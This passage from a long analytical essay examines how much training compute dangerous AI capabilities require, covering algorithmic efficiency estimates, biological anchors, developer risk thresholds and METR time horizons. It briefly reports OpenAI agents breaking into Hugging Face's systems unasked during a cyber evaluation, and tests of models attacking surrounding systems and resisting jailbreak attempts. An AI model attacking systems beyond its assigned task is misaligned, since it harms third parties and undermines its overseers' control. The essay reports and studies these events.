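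600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data)

Only improvements in learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for training, by a factor of 40 in total, or 1.7 per year. The hardware gain counts towards price-performance, and much of the engineering gain counts towards utilisation.

Byrnes suspects that company figures mix these up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and his estimate included better ways of running a model on its hardware. Suppose a company's utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it expands a cluster, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. If they record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, an analyst who also uses 60% in the formula for training compute counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes has no experience of training language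 models and offers his breakdown as a rough guess, but such double counting would be an error whatever the exact factors are.

**Distillation**, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, produces some of the largest apparent gains. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A developer with 10^25 FLOP and no access to a stronger model cannot use distillation to exceed what 10^25 FLOP can achieve. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability much more than the compute needed to reach it first.

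Data from Mertens and colleagues fit this pattern. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a fixed, low score on a harder version of MMLU shrank 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it shrank about 8,000-fold. But at the top of the range, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

Post-training is the largest omission from the older estimates. If a gain like the roughly tenfold saving from reasoning methods arrives within a two-year period, it multiplies the annual rate measured over that period by 3.2, even if no similar gain follows. Epoch AI's best guess for the efficiency gain across all of training is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

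The table applies each rate to the requirement of 10^27 FLOP from the earlier example.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Fall per year | Requirement in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms since 2018 | Byrnes | 1.3× | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Public designs and data, small models | Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| One image-recognition score | Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | 1.2 × 10^26 |
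| Pretraining of language models | Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Progress shared by all developers | Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | 7 × 10^24 |
| All training, best guess | Epoch AI | 10× | 10^23 |
| Catching up with earlier models, median | MIRI | 16× | 1.5 × 10^22 |

The results span more than four orders of magnitude. The fastest rates are the least suitable for a four-year projection because they come from short periods and partly reflect small models learning from large ones. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. For a developer without a stronger model to train from, a central rate of 2 to 3 times a year is reasonable, but 10 can't be ruled out.

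All these rates describe capabilities that some model already had, but the compute gap often concerns a capability that no model has yet. In *GATE*, a model of the economics of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) caution that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for old capabilities than at producing new ones. Hernandez and Brown thought, by contrast, that the largest reductions in compute often come before a capability first appears. For instance, they thought that scaling up an early game-playing system to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo's own methods did.

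### The falling price of a fixed score

The cost of running models provides separate evidence about efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Their largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then fitted

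log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

after transforming the scores to allow for the ceiling at 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls for a constant score. The main results use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Price observations | Fall in price per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 |
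| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32 |

Prices thus fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, though the software data are too sparse to establish any decline. To isolate the effect of better methods, the study used only open models, which sell for close to the cost of running them because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year. This result depends on restricting the sample to the best-value models. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, before any adjustment for hardware.

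Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. One reason for the higher figures is that Epoch AI measured the price per token, and newer reasoning models use more tokens per question. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. Epoch AI's data also began in 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and each of its trends relied on far fewer models, so one cheap release can produce an enormous annual rate. For example, a tenfold fall over four months is a 1,000-fold fall when extended to a year.

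Much of the variation is real, however. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of achieving the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Over a longer period, from late 2022 to late 2024, the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell 280-fold, or about 17-fold a year, according to a figure cited in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026).

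None of these rates can be used as *g*, because they measure the cost of using a model rather than creating one. Byrnes attributes most of the threefold annual gain in inference efficiency to distillation, which requires someone to have trained a larger model first. Although the price of reaching any fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

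### Trading training compute for inference compute

The same capability can come from a lot of training and little computation per task, or the reverse. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes early examples from games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied on rules written by people and examined more than 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo's networks had learned which moves were promising, so it examined far fewer positions, even though Go is a harder game than chess.

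A language model can use extra inference compute to reason for longer or to make several attempts. Accuracy typically rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute, so each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last. For independent attempts, the arithmetic is simple:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. As with practice during training, that is much easier for a software attack than for a laboratory procedure.

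Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP succeeds at a task 90% of the time on its first attempt, and one trained with 10^25 FLOP succeeds 5% of the time. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so the larger model might have a trillion active parameters and the smaller one 100 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, and 100,000 tokens per attempt:

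larger model, one attempt: 2 × 10^12 × 10^5 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

smaller model, 45 attempts: 45 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^5 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model uses 7 × 10^17 FLOP more on each task but saves 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP in training, so the larger model uses less total compute only after about 1.4 billion tasks. A company with millions of customers could run that many, but a group planning a few hundred attacks never would. The group therefore needs 10^25 FLOP for training rather than 10^27, which makes its compute gap 100 times smaller.

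Reasoning models make a similar trade, so part of the tenfold reduction in pretraining compute credited to them comes from shifting computation from training to use. An estimate of *g* that includes this reduction should state how much inference compute each model used.

Extra attempts can't replace training indefinitely. If the smaller model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, it would need about 23,000 attempts for the same 90% chance. If it lacked essential knowledge, no number of attempts would be enough.

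## Estimating the requirement from brains and evolution

Efficiency trends show how fast the computation required for an ability falls, but not how much would be required at first for an ability that no machine has yet shown. The oldest way to estimate that starting point is to work out how much computation a human brain does, or how much it took for evolution to produce one, and infer what a machine would need. These estimates concern AI with broadly human abilities, and biology offers no similar guide for a narrow skill such as finding software flaws.

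### How fast a brain computes

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10^13 operations per second. He worked out how much computing a program would need to do the retina's job, then scaled that up to the whole brain. He chose the retina because scientists understood its calculations better than those of any other part of the brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's figure.

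The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second ≈ 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals per second

Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith compared this with three other approaches. The first scales up from artificial systems that do the work of a known brain region, as Moravec did. The second uses physics to calculate the most computation the brain's energy supply could support, and the third looks at how fast information moves around the brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right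 software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of just under 10^15 FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's central figure one chip computes about as fast as one brain. But that is the speed needed to run a mind that already exists. The training requirement is a total number of operations, and estimating it from the brain's speed takes further assumptions.

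### A lifetime of learning

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out six ways to use biology to estimate the total computation required for transformative AI (TAI). TAI is software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by making the economy grow ten times as fast. Cotra's figures are for AI built with the methods of 2020.

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain does while its owner grows up and learns. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

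10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Developers passed this total years ago. GPT-3 used about a third of it, GPT-4 about 20 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra probably between 800 and 3,100 times as much. Measured from Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos, the gap is negative:

log10(10^24 ÷ 1.3 × 10^27) = −3.1

So a lifetime's worth of arithmetic is not enough by itself. GPT-4's training used 20 lifetimes' worth, and it did not set off a new industrial revolution. An error in the brain estimate is unlikely to explain this, because even at 10^17 FLOP/s a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 3 exceeded in 2025. With a better training method, 10^24 FLOP might still be enough, since children learn with that much. Models trained with today's methods learn much less from each example than a person does, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra has learned as much as a thousand people.

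Cotra never expected 10^24 to be enough and set the median for this anchor about a thousand times higher, at 10^27. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn from scratch. Cotra also cited a brief comparison of technology with nature, which found that human-made devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to produce. If training resembles production, the larger range applies.

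### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra gave most weight to anchors that start from the size of the brain and use the training patterns of existing neural networks to work out the rest:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of its own experience. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times the brain's rate, assuming that human designs are somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

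H, the *horizon length*, is how much experience one example takes. More precisely, it is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer at once, while running a research project might take a year. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the central values give:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

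Cotra's own median for long horizons is 10^38. She combined whole probability distributions rather than central values, so this calculation doesn't always come so close to her median. For short horizons, it gives 2 × 10^32, while her median is 10^31.

| Horizon | Typical length of one example | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
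| Long | 1 year | 10^38 |

The seven orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows come almost entirely from H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for long horizons is that a transformative system would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, so training a system to have it might require feedback over similar periods.

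Developers can shorten the horizon in several ways. People can rate each step of a job instead of waiting for the outcome, and a model can learn a long task as a chain of short ones, such as writing an essay one good sentence at a time. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, a small part of a match, but it beat strong human players because its quick reflexes made up for mediocre strategy. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language summary of Cotra's work, reports that reviewers argued about the horizon lengths more than any other part, and that some thought hers were too long.

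### The genome and the history of life

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters. Human DNA holds about 750 million bytes of information, which is all evolution could adjust to build a brain. A model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes would need far fewer examples, which would lower the median to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network, which would have to do millions of operations with each parameter instead of the usual 1 to 100. She also noted that, by the same reasoning, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million, yet several attempts had failed. She found the genome more plausible as a guide to how much a model must learn over long horizons, with the rest learned through ordinary short-horizon training.

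For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Tiny animals dominate the total, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a microscopic worm:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

She expected this to be more than enough, because engineers can do better than natural selection. Animal populations were much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy measure of intelligence. By this estimate, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, but it could do much more than the simplest animals with neurons.

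Other ways of doing the calculation give very different totals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) covers the main criticisms, including the objection from some critics that Cotra counted brains but left out the world they evolved in. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would bring the total to about 10^60 FLOP. A limit based on the sunlight reaching the Earth and the minimum energy that physics allows for a computation gives 10^45. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the efficiency of real brains and bodies, they got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, close to Cotra's figure. The estimate may also be too low because of a selection effect, since intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. If our ancestors were lucky, a typical rerun of evolution could take up to a million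 times as much computation.

### Turning six anchors into one distribution

At Cotra's 2020 price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million and 10^25 about $100 million. If either amount were enough, some company would probably have paid for it and built the system already. She therefore began by ruling out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and reducing the probability of those up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28 FLOP.

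She then gave each anchor a weight and added them up:

chance that C FLOP is enough = sum over anchors of (weight × chance that C is enough on that anchor)

The last column of the table below shows the gap from Nesov's figure for Mythos, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, converted to 2020 methods. If efficiency improved 2.7-fold a year for six years, that figure is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

| Anchor | Weight | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Gap in 2026 (powers of ten) |
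|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | −1.7 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 1.3 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3.8 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 4.8 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 8.3 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 11.3 |
| More than any anchor | 10% | None | None |

The overall median is near the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At that level, the medium-horizon anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, and the three anchors with lower requirements contribute most of their combined 35%, for a total close to 50%. A run of that size would cost about $75 trillion at the H100's rental price in October 2026, allowing for six years of better methods.

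Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, every gap in the table would shrink by 3.4, which would make the short-horizon gap negative and reduce the medium-horizon gap to 1.4.

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less computation would work at 80%, but could see how someone might say one in three. That change alone would push the median above 10^38 FLOP. The extreme anchors have little effect on the middle of the distribution. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, notes that using only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result. Combined with Cotra's projections of spending, prices and methods, the distribution gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

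### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

A single compute requirement suggests that little happens until a system meets it. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses two requirements. The first is like Cotra's but applies to AI that can do every cognitive task people are paid for, and Davidson's best guess for it was 10^36 FLOP using 2020 methods. The second is for AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was that this needs 10,000 times less effective compute, or 10^32 FLOP.

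The time between the two points depends on the distance and the speed:

years to cross = distance in powers of ten ÷ average growth in powers of ten per year

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. Davidson expected growth to speed up, because systems that can do a fifth of all tasks would earn money, which would attract investment in larger training runs, and would take over part of the work of designing chips and improving training methods. Each advance would let AI do more tasks, which would speed up the next advance. Davidson's median estimate for the whole transition was about three years. According to Alexander, adding this feedback moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

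The distance of four powers of ten is as much a judgement as Cotra's weights. Cotra's figures put short-horizon and long-horizon tasks seven powers of ten apart, so the crossing could take considerably longer if the first fifth of tasks were mostly short and the last few were very long. The starting point is also uncertain. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, the largest training runs of 2026 are still about 200 times short of the 20% requirement, while if it improves tenfold a year, the largest runs passed that requirement some time ago.

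Davidson's approach is better than a single threshold for studying danger, because a system could become dangerous well before it can do everything. An AI that automates much of AI research might need far less than 10^36 FLOP, and it would shorten the time needed to reach the remaining capabilities.

### Does a brain's computation tell us what a machine needs?

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, rejects the whole method. He argues that machines use computation so differently from brains that we can learn almost nothing about how much a machine needs from how much a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison looks absurd because we know how brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing their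 computation would look just as absurd if we understood equally well how they use it.

One known difference between brains and chips is speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far fewer operations that way. More generally, the computation required falls as researchers learn more about building minds, but nobody has charted that knowledge or how much computation each advance would save.

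Better methods would make Cotra's figures too high. But Yudkowsky also suspected that the kind of network she had in mind would not reach human ability at any size. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If he was right, her figures would not set an upper limit on the computation needed.

Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the anchors are meant to bound the requirement rather than pinpoint it. If brute-force training of a brain-sized network would work with some amount of computation, then once developers can afford that amount, they can use that method or any cheaper one found by then. New inventions can only lower the requirement, so Cotra's figure is a soft upper limit. She had made the same argument in her report.

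The disagreement is therefore about whether the brute-force method would work at all. Karnofsky thought that something not far from the GPT design was a strong contender, given decades of further ideas. Later evidence favours his side. Alexander finds that by 2026 larger training runs had continued to bring fairly predictable gains, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. The reasoning methods of 2024 come closest to such a change, but developers applied them to the same kind of network.

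Even if 10^38 FLOP is an upper limit on the requirement, 10^28 might be enough. The anchors can therefore support a claim that dangerous AI is feasible this century, but not that it is still far away. Karnofsky accepts that someone who expects AI soon for other reasons needn't change their mind because of the anchors. The lifetime anchor doesn't provide a lower limit either, since nothing suggests that the brain learns as efficiently as physics allows.

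### How much depends on hardware growth

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a different objection, that the conclusion of Cotra's long report depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any requirement, even rerunning evolution. In nostalgebraist's figures, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% if hardware improved about nine-million-fold, 52% if it improved about 900-fold and 34% if it did not improve at all.

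These figures show that hardware matters, but they don't rule out an effect from the anchors. Cotra's distribution covers about 20 powers of ten, so each tenfold improvement in hardware should add roughly five or six percentage points. The drop from 78% to 34% over seven powers of ten fits that. A narrower distribution would make the result more sensitive to hardware in some ranges and insensitive to it in others.

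The objection is strongest for the expensive anchors. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1 billion at 2026 rental prices. Raising the budget to $1 trillion would add three powers of ten, enough to close the short-horizon gap of 1.3 powers without any improvement in chips. Spending the world's annual output, a little over $100 trillion, would add five. Closing the long-horizon gap of 8.3 would still take decades of falling hardware prices or much better methods.

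Alexander answered in 2026 that continued hardware growth is a background assumption, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful if one accepts that assumption. He also thinks human-level AI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption would matter little.

But Alexander accepts nostalgebraist's broader point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has examined closely. The most important number was the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be much higher than Cotra assumed. She had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model, and she based it largely on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition.

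## Estimating the requirement from tested models

Cotra based her estimates on brains and evolution because no model in 2020 had the abilities whose compute requirements she wanted to estimate. Since then, developers have built models with some of the dangerous abilities they had defined in advance, and analysts can look up roughly how much compute those models took. For an ability that no model has yet, analysts can measure how test results improve as compute grows and extend the trend.

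### The first model to pass

A developer defines a dangerous capability and tests each new model for it. When one model fails and its successor passes, the requirement should lie between them:

compute of the model that failed < training requirement ≤ compute of the model that passed

If training compute grows fivefold a year, and a frontier model passes a test that a model from a year earlier failed, the training compute required is known to within a factor of five. For models six months apart, the factor is 2.2. Both estimates assume that the developer trained the two models in the same way, which is rarely true. The upper limit is more reliable than the lower one, because a pass proves that the compute was enough, while a failure might only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little inference compute.

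Developers also tend to act before tests clearly show that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy requires a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, though it had not established that the model did.

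OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching that level in June 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a web browser and other software for its user, as High as a precaution. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

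A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks that use them, known as zero-day exploits. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

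| Date | Threshold | Model | Developer's position | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ASL-3, weapons | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule it out | 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High | 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | An OpenAI model | Treated it as High | 2 × 10^25 to 10^27 |
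| September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold met | 0.8 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Neither company has published the compute behind any of these models, and the first three ranges are only plausible limits. Their low end is the estimated compute for GPT-4, which most leading models of 2025 probably matched or modestly exceeded. The high end for the 2025 models is the compute for Grok 4, then the largest run on record. That range is centered on 10^26 FLOP, with a factor of five either way. The upper limit for the February model is 10^27 FLOP, since OpenAI's capacity in 2025 left little room for a bigger run. The range for Astra is based on its reported chip count and is centered on 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, with a factor of two either way, or more if the chip count is wrong.

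The gap for the ASL-3 threshold, measured from Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos, is between −0.4 and −1.8 powers of ten. The negative gap means that the largest runs of 2026 used well over the amount of computation at which Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. A model that would actually get an amateur all the way to a weapon might need far more computation.

Frontier developers already have enough compute to reach the Critical cyber threshold. Astra reached it, so Astra's compute, which is known to within a factor of several, is an upper limit on the requirement. OpenAI rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but without an estimate of Sol's compute there is no lower limit. The requirement applies only to the methods of 2026. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, matching Astra would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2027 and 2 × 10^26 a year later.

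### From a passed test to a real attack

OpenAI based the Critical rating on automated tests and work with experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for publicly known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote far fewer tokens and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

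Sol might have done some of the same work with a larger inference budget, so the training requirement may be lower than Astra's total suggests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026. Both models, working unaided, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

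That network had no active defenders, and the institute tested the models with their safeguards off. A real company may notice an intruder, block it and repair the flaw. An ordinary customer of OpenAI also has to get past the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's collection of tricks to get a model to do forbidden cyber work, and Sol refused 59%. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The gap has therefore closed mainly for whoever controls the model's weights, meaning its developer or a thief.

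But some models can break into defended systems. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Astra was not involved, so a model that OpenAI had not rated Critical carried out the attack. OpenAI later simulated that situation, with safeguards off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

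### Measuring ability in hours of human work

No one has yet built a system that can do all of an AI company's research, the extreme form of the self-improvement capability in OpenAI's framework. To estimate what such a system would require, analysts need a scale that continues past what current models can do. The most widely used one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve:

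chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^s)

Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task, and s sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may work much faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

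To extrapolate, take a working month of 167 hours as the target:

log2(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in September 2027. A line from the March 2025 figure to the November 2026 figure gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, which moves the date to October 2027. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every seven months on average, which would move it to June 2028. The faster rates are probably the better guide, because progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI finds that growth on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024 and growth on Epoch's own index of capabilities by 90% in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

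Even people who follow these trends closely have misjudged them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast made in January, when the record was about five hours, that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do almost all of the old tasks and few long ones remained to test it on. METR's new tasks partly fix this but make figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

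The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR takes the average time of people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for people who failed, tasks that few people attempted and tasks that nobody finished, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. That would put the current record between 12 and 62 hours and shift the date of a one-month horizon by about four months. The check could not rule out that METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

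The difficulty of multiplying the horizon by a given factor also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in the early years came from crossing this range. Outside it, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line, which is some reassurance for extrapolating from 27 hours.

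A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on that sort of task. METR's update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

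Models show the same weakness in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. Defining an automated researcher as a model with a one-month horizon on checkable tasks would probably set the requirement too low.

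### How the horizon depends on compute

METR's trend runs against the calendar, so it gives a date and not an amount of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected the two. They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. They then assume that researchers improve A by running experiments, and that the supply of computation is what holds them back. After a short adjustment period, this gives

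growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. Steady growth going into F produces steady growth coming out only if F is a power law, so the horizon must be proportional to (A × C)^γ for some constant γ. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, then

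growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

The theory predicts that, among models a developer trained in the same way but at different sizes, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which together covered about four orders of magnitude in compute. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

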